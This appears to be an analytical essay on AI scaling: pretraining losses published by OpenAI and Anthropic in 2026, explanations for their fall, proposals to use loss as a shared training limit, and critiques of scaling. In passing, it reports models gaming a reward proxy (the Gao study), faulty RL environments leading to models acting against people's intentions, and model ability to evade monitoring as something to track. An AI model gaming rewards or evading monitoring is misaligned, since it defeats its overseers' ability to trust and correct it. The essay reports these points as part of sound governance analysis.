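The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch's scale. The losses are probably similar because OpenAI started from the same or nearly the same pretrained model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside attempt to work out how the models are related, describes o1 and its successors as base models such as GPT-4o with further training.

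Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to RL. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI introduced training on long chains of reasoning, and the score rose by 15.5 points. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI says it increased both training compute and thinking time about tenfold, and the score rose by another 6.5 points. So about 70% of the 22 points came with the new method and 30% with scaling it up. The split is rough, because o1 also used more compute than GPT-4o, and o3 also included improvements to the method. Larger pretraining runs alone would have produced neither gain.

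RL was already decades old, and the new models fit Sutton's advice to favour search and learning. They fit much less well with the narrower slogan that developers need only a bigger pretrained model.

GPT-4.5 also did better in the table than its reputation suggests. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, which had come out nine months earlier. In Epoch AI's data, the best non-reasoning models gained only about 6 points a year, so GPT-4.5 was ahead of that trend. But o1 had come out two months before GPT-4.5 and scored higher, starting from a smaller model.

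Anthropic's models followed a similar course. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model that could think at length before answering.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

Companies had treated their pretraining losses as secrets, so outsiders could only guess whether pretraining had really stalled. Pachocki published OpenAI's on November 22, 2026. He called perplexity the key to understanding AI's progress and proposed that companies use it to agree on limits. As he explains, training a predictor is equivalent to training a compressor. A file needs about −log₂(p) bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p, so a lower loss means a smaller file:

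| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| The model that began producing major mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 |
| Level for which Pachocki describes his expectations | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 0.98–1.01 |

At the last level, the model would be about as uncertain about each token of OpenAI's code as someone guessing a coin toss. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms, like the one in mathematics, could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast is about ability and goes well beyond the loss curve. Its one precedent is the model at a loss of 0.76, and nobody had announced beforehand that a model would produce major mathematics at that loss.

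OpenAI measured the losses on its own code because public text may have been in the training data. The team behind GPT-4.5 had already preferred loss to benchmarks. Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, reports that the team believed small improvements in loss signalled disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

Cotra and Denain, working with a colleague at METR, plotted the losses of the 13 models against their dates. They fitted two connected straight lines, choosing the meeting point that best matched the data, and left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, the decline became between four and ten times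 as fast, depending on how one fits the trend.

The factor depends on the period chosen, because most of the fall before 2026 happened in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years later. Starting the earlier line at GPT-4 makes it flatter and the factor larger. Averaging over the whole period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026 gives a fall of about 0.04 a year, less than twice the earlier rate.

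At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in five or six months. At the earlier rate, that would take about three years. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, since the recent one would reach a loss of zero in about five years, and no model can predict code perfectly.

### How the forecasts turned out

The late 2024 reports that pretraining had stalled were largely right about OpenAI. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models showed almost no improvement in loss from GPT-4 until GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz concludes that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

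But progress did not stall. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by more than 10 points, from 136.6 in September 2024 to 147.1 in April 2025, during the seven months when talk of a wall was loudest. At the old rate of 6 points a year, it would have risen by about 3.5. Epoch AI found that the top score has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. In another analysis, Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of those models and of reinforcement learning.

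Sutskever's advice to scale the right thing therefore held up better than his forecast about pretraining. Despite the shortage of text, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell further in 2026 than in the almost three years before it. His forecast could still be partly right, because it was about pretraining "as we know it", and companies rarely reveal how much of their newer training text comes from people, other models or repetition.

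Marcus declared scaling dead about two months before OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast. His doubts about reasoning have held up no better. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October 2026 solutions to open mathematical problems came with a complete proof checked by Lean. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute on average, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Marcus can fairly say that these systems were more than scaled-up predictors, since they relied on RL and long reasoning. He had also called for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and a language model that writes proofs for a symbolic checker does this.

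He, Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that scaling pretraining alone would never lead to AGI. The companies did not test this, since they added other methods as soon as those gave better results. They also do not agree on a definition of AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about compute is hard to score, because it allows for "a couple of orders of magnitude" or none at all, which covers most outcomes. Their point about model size looks better supported. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and one of the leaders of OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, said in December 2026 that people overestimate the compute behind Claude. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Ord's figure for GPT-4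 is 2 × 10^25, so these models used less than five times as much.

If training compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4's release, it would have been above 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Anthropic reached the frontier with less than a tenth of that. Much of its gain must therefore have come from better data, better methods or compute spent outside the final training run, for example on experiments and thinking time. The estimates that attribute the largest share of progress to compute cover earlier years and may not apply to 2026.

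Narayanan and Kapoor expected that models would improve greatly from their own practice only in exceptional areas, and named programming as a candidate. Mathematics and programming were the areas of fastest progress. But success on the paid freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index also rose quickly, and many of those projects have no automatic check. Their warning that a change can't be predicted from a trend line was better supported. They were warning of a plateau, but the fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 couldn't be predicted from the earlier flat losses either.

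### Explanations for the fall in 2026

A delay at OpenAI could account for much of the sudden change. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong recalls that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used hardware it already had available. Outsiders estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for one more in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative has to be more convincing, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

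Rough arithmetic supports gw. If the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured on web text also held for OpenAI's code, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take (0.90/0.76)^20, or about 30, times the compute. Two years of fivefold annual growth give a factor of 25. The delayed compute would therefore nearly be enough on its own, and two years of ordinary algorithmic progress would more than make up the rest.

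However, the answer depends on the assumptions. With an exponent of 0.155, the factor is 16 if the irreducible loss is 0.5 and 58 if it is 0.6. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the exponent or irreducible loss for its code, or how much compute the models used.

Better data could have the same effect as more compute. Raschka had argued for a year that pretraining was progressing but boring, and expects some further gains from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. As well as bringing any general gains, a larger share of code would lower OpenAI's measured loss directly, because OpenAI measures it on code. That loss could fall quickly even if the model's predictions of history books or conversation improved much less. A second curve, measured on ordinary prose, would help distinguish a general improvement from one in programming.

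AI systems may also have sped up the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR study of Anthropic, published earlier in November 2026. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast as before, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the speed-up.

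A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers another explanation for the same speed-up. On the Epoch index, each company's pace of progress has roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's doubling came with reasoning models, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research, so Anthropic's may be the same effect of large-scale RL a year later. If so, AI assistance is not needed to explain the speed-up.

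The timing of the fall in OpenAI's loss also counts against AI help as the main cause. If Brockman's description is accurate, people in 2024 and 2025 did much of the research behind the first drop. AI help is a better candidate for the months that followed. In that case, the delay would explain the start of the fall but not all of its length.

The break might also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small, though Mowshowitz doubts the explanation. A change of tokenizer could affect the comparison. If GPT-4o's tokens were 8% longer than GPT-4's on this code, its loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.837 in GPT-4's tokens, and the apparent standstill between the two models would be a sizeable improvement. A single tokenizer change in 2024 could therefore flatten the curve before the break, but it would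 not produce a steep fall two years later.

Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in early 2026 in either the Epoch index or its own METR Capability Index. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers hypothesize in a research note of December 5, 2026, that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, or roughly, how much they gain from thinking longer. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mostly in that respect from 2024 to 2025, and more in pretraining in 2026. Because models can think as long as they need when tested for the indexes, both kinds of improvement would raise their scores, and the indexes could rise steadily throughout. The hypothesis fits the scores of GPT-4o and o3, but it requires some luck, since the balance between the two sources of progress would have had to shift at the right moment.

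### Anthropic's curve and the limits of loss

Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to train past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's losses in return.

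Anthropic's curve begins with the first Claude model in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports a large drop in loss for the November model and a marked rise in capability over Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

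That difference helps test the rival explanations. A flaw in OpenAI's dataset cannot have bent Anthropic's curve, which comes from different code. Anthropic had no long standstill, so it had less delayed progress to catch up on and its curve bends less, as gw's account implies. The small acceleration that remains must have another cause, such as better data or AI help. Because each company uses its own code, only the slopes can be compared, and only loosely.

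Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- It misses what models gain from RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, although o3 scored 12 points higher.
- Companies could get round it. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a developer could change the training set-up so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed as capable, at almost no cost.
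- It would push companies toward more RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks with rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

The second drawback is that companies could optimise for the proxy instead of what it stands for, as the language model did in the study by Gao and colleagues. Loss has been a good guide partly because nobody had a reason to make it look bad. Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the degree to which AI speeds up AI research. The other three measures are closer to what the limits are for, but they are harder to determine and have no scaling laws of their own.

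### A curve without compute

Both companies' curves show loss against date, so neither is a scaling law. Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

A plot of loss against time does not show whether an improvement came from more compute or better methods. Suppose two companies each lower their loss from 0.90 to 0.76 in one year, one by using 30 times as much compute with the same methods, and the other by finding methods that are 30 times as efficient and using the same compute. Their losses look identical when plotted against time. When plotted against compute, the first company has moved right along its old curve, while the second has moved straight down to a new curve.

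To repeat its success, the first company needs another 30-fold increase in compute, and it can use its old curve to predict roughly what loss that would produce. The second needs more discoveries, which no curve can predict. OpenAI and Anthropic probably relied on both compute and discoveries, and their published losses do not show how much each contributed. The rate of 0.156 a year therefore describes OpenAI's progress in 2026 well but is a poor basis for forecasting 2027.

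## Whether scaling is itself a fashion

Critics argue that scaling is itself a fashion, and that it won partly because it suited the available money, chips and benchmarks, while its rivals were never fairly tested. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) observe that people increasingly treat it as common sense that larger AI systems are better. If that belief spread without evidence of better results at equal data, compute and tuning, it is a fashion.

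### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks. By her account, most of the components, including backpropagation (which works out how to adjust each parameter) and convolutional networks for images, existed about three decades before the field widely accepted deep networks.

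The ordinary processors of the time (CPUs) ran instructions largely one after another and fetched data from memory through a single channel. This made them slow at training neural networks. Training is mostly matrix multiplication, which involves huge numbers of simple operations that could run at the same time. The rival symbolic approach, in which people wrote knowledge as if-then rules, ran well on CPUs and had two popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog.

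In the 2000s researchers began to train networks on graphics processors (GPUs), video game chips that do many operations at once. Hooker compares two papers on recognising cats. In the first, from 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores. A year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This history shows that hardware can hold back a good idea for decades. It is weaker evidence that hardware has made a bad idea succeed, since neural networks, which GPUs now favour, are the idea that earlier hardware held back.

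But today's chips may be holding back other methods. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says that a design pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore build for methods that are already popular. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that current chips may also be holding back text diffusion, and diffusion models did improve more than ordinary language models when trained on repeated text.

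The hardware lottery also makes it harder to compare methods fairly at equal compute. Suppose two methods reach the same loss with the same number of operations, but GPUs run one of them ten times more slowly. At equal cost, the slower method gets a tenth of the compute, and with a scaling exponent of 0.05 its loss is 12% higher. A company that picks the faster method has good evidence for its choice, but that evidence applies only to the chips it can buy today.

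Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She recommends long-term public and private funding for unusual chips, and software that lets researchers test an algorithm cheaply on many kinds of hardware. These measures could help researchers find a neglected method, but they are not evidence that a better one exists.

### Small models that beat large ones

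The 2020 essay also argued that extra parameters were bringing smaller and smaller returns. Between two versions of Inception, an image network, the parameter count rose from 21.8 to 41.1 million while accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Almost doubling the parameters thus reduced errors by about 6%. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a language model's parameters lowers its loss by about 5%. Although the two measures differ, a small return that a critic takes as a sign of exhaustion can be consistent with a power law's predictions.

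Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* makes the case at greater length. Much of its evidence had appeared in Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Over time, more and more of the models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

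Parameters are only one part of scale, however. Falcon 180B is 22 times larger than Llama-3 8B, but it used only about five times the compute because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. Llama-3 8B still won with about a fifth of the compute, which is impressive and shows how much data and methods matter.

The leaderboard plot does not show that scaling had stopped working, because it compares the best small model with every large one, including the poor ones, and their developers used different data and methods. Scaling would have stopped working if a large model did no better than a small one trained the same way. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* likewise reports that open models with 70 and 123 billion parameters had overtaken the original GPT-4, but its author does not expect models to keep shrinking.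 Scientific American reported that companies were releasing very capable small models while the compute behind a typical leading model doubled every five months.

Hooker credits much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction tuning, distillation and chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI's models improved sharply from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss, which supports her view of the limits of pretraining. But distillation and long reasoning still need compute outside the model's own training run.

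Hooker now has a financial stake in her view. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes her start-up, Adaption Labs, as a bet against ever-larger models. She told Kahn in February 2026 that improvements would no longer come from simply building bigger models. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster that month, although nobody outside the company knows how much of the fall came from model size. Companies that sell access to large models have a far bigger financial stake in the opposite view.

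### How benchmarks narrowed the field

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the dominance of scaling to benchmarks. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and tracked five approaches to AI through 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

Until the late 1980s, they write, AI had rival schools and no agreed way to decide between them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then began funding speech recognition through contests. Each team's program transcribed unseen recordings, and the most accurate one won. In 1987 a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical program beat the rule-based one decisively.

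Researchers used a single score to settle arguments that debate had not, but the score didn't measure a method's other virtues, such as being easy to explain or needing little data. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables of final accuracy later replaced most of these curves, so researchers largely gave up the tool that Cortes and colleagues had used to compare classifiers. Scaling laws depend on the same tool.

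After AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, publications on deep learning rose sharply. Publications on other methods stayed level, so their share of the fast-growing field fell. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, a field organised around one approach and one measure of success. They think this monoculture sustains itself. The safest way for a researcher to get a record score is to make a small change to the model that holds the current record. Larger models reliably raise scores, which gives power to companies with data and chips, and those companies prefer a predictable gain to a risky idea. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance".

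Popularity can also produce the results that seem to justify it. As *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains, a method that wins recognition attracts more follow-up research and tuning. Its scores then rise, and people conclude that it was better all along.

The publication counts are good evidence that research narrowed, but they cannot show that it did so without good reason, because the same pattern would appear if deep learning were simply better. AlexNet's error was more than 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's. Koch and Peterson stress that AlexNet was not a major intellectual advance, since its design was nearly that of LeNet, enlarged from about 10,000 parameters to 60 million and trained on GPUs. But a method that can make good use of 6,000 times as many parameters has a real merit. Koch and Peterson's counts also end in 2018, before the scaling laws for language models.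 They do not call the monoculture a mistake, and they think it is impossible to answer whether such a field produces knowledge better than open-ended research does.

*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) cites their work and proposes, as a remedy, putting ideas at the centre of machine-learning research instead of scores or theorems. A researcher would state an idea about how models work, derive a "signature" it should leave in a modern model, and design an experiment to look for it. In a hypothetical case study, a simplified theory implies that language models stick more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. The signature is that the output becomes more similar to the prompt as prompt length increases. The experiment looks for this in prompts of 10 to 200 tokens and uses a network without attention as a control.

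The proposal would let small laboratories contribute without large computers. But an invented case study is not evidence that the field would progress faster. Small experiments also miss methods that help only at scale, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Diaz-Rodriguez lists the Chinchilla paper as an example of benchmark-driven engineering, but the paper's scaling law fits the proposal rather well because it predicts a visible pattern that an experiment could fail to find.

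### Forecasts that could have failed

Scaling was not very fashionable in language modelling when GPT-3 appeared. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* says the GPT-3 paper met "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says many people expected the extra size to bring diminishing or even negative returns.

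Gwern, who wrote both essays, is an advocate of scaling, and he describes the mood from memory rather than from a survey. Hooker was already describing a "bigger is better" race in 2020. They may both be right, because large image networks were popular while few people expected size to improve language models so much. An unpopular idea can also become fashionable later. Microsoft and Nvidia seem to have imitated GPT-3 with MT-NLG, which suggests that this happened to scaling.

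A stronger defence is that researchers published or recorded numerical forecasts before they knew the results:

| Forecast | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's loss | OpenAI's 2020 curve, from much smaller models | Matched |
| Best model size grows as C^0.73 | The same experiments | Wrong; DeepMind found about C^0.5 |
| Chinchilla beats Gopher, a model four times its size | More than 400 smaller runs | Correct |
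| GPT-4's loss | Models with at most 1/10,000 of its compute | Very close |
| GPT-4's programming scores | Models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute | Accurate, except on the easiest problems |

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of the 2020 law to this kind of prediction rather than to the size of its exponents. The wrong forecast also supports the view that scaling is more than a fashion, because it was definite enough for DeepMind to refute, and developers changed course afterwards. Such success is not routine, however, and Lourie and colleagues write that the promise of predictable performance at large scale has "proved difficult to keep".

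Later claims about scaling were often much harder to prove wrong. In the caption to its o1 charts, which Forethought reproduces, OpenAI wrote only that performance "smoothly improves" with more compute for training and for thinking. The compute axes had no numbers, so there was no forecast to check. Sutskever advised scaling "the right thing" without saying what that was or how much improvement to expect, and the strong scaling hypothesis is equally vague. Khatri and colleagues' forecast for reinforcement learning is an exception.

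The meaning of "scaling" has broadened since 2020, when it mostly meant adding parameters. After Chinchilla it meant adding parameters and tokens together, then improving the data as well, and from 2024 it also included RL and thinking time. More of each may well help, but the laws of 2020 and 2022 cover only pretraining loss, so they can't be used to predict how much more RL or thinking time would help. Someone who calls all of these "scaling" can credit it with almost any success, including the part of o1's gain that came from a new training method.

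### What large models needed first

Compute lowers loss reliably only when several other things are in place:

| Condition | How large language models meet it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predicting the next token gives a signal at every token and rewards ever finer knowledge of the text | One of a GAN's two networks can overpower the other |
| Data | Web text contains learnable patterns of every degree of rarity | On the narrow fastMRI scans, larger networks brought no lasting gain |
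| Architecture | Residual connections and normalisation keep deep transformers stable | The Performer improved much more slowly with compute |
| Optimizer | Adam and its successors keep lowering the loss in very large models | Settings that suit one size can be wrong for another, as in OpenAI's 2020 study |
| Infrastructure | Many chips work together reliably for a long time | A bug that reveals a little of the text to be predicted may do no harm in a small model but ruin a large one |

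GPT-3 depended on methods that researchers had to invent first, including the Adam optimizer (2014), residual connections (2015) and the transformer (2017). A researcher in 2005 who made a network much deeper and found that it performed worse would have had sound evidence against scaling the networks of that time. The success of scaling is therefore also a success of earlier research on methods. This suggests a narrower reading of "The Bitter Lesson", in which the methods that last are those that remove an obstacle to using more compute.

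These conditions also make it hard to judge an alternative by an early failure. It may fail only because it lacks a suitable optimizer or efficient software, as neural networks once lacked GPUs.

### Telling a justified consensus from a fashion

A fair trial would give two teams the same total budget. One would train the largest model it could with a standard recipe, and the other would try something different, such as a smaller model that keeps learning during use. The budget would have to cover tuning, failed runs, teacher models and the models' thinking time, because a team could otherwise hide compute in any of them. Organisers would report the results at equal FLOP and at equal cost to show how much the hardware favoured either side.

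The teams would repeat the contest at several budgets, since a method that trails at small budgets can lead at larger ones. Supporters of each approach would tune it themselves, have time to write efficient software for it, and record a forecast before the largest run. If the alternative won and developers ignored the result, their attachment to scale would be a fashion. If the alternative fell further behind as the budget grew, the consensus would be justified, at least for that alternative on the chips used.

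Researchers have run partial versions of such a trial. DARPA's speech contests compared the accuracy of truly different approaches on the same unseen recordings, but did not equalise compute. The experiments by Tay and colleagues and by Gundlach and colleagues support choosing the transformer over other architectures, but they compare architectures for scaled-up networks and do not test an alternative to scaling up.

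Some investors are now funding more radical attempts. Adaption Labs is working on ways to adapt a model to each task without changing its parameters, for example by choosing among small add-on models when a question arrives. Kahn describes two other companies founded around the start of 2026. Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, started Core Automation to look for new methods of continuous learning, and David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, started Ineffable Intelligence to focus on reinforcement learning.

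Adaption has $50 million, while large companies spend billions on training, so a failure would be weak evidence of how its methods would do with equal resources. A success on that budget would be much stronger evidence. Silver's company would test a different part of the consensus. If a system that learned mainly from its own actions overtook today's models using enormous amounts of compute, that would be evidence against pretraining on human text but in favour of scale.
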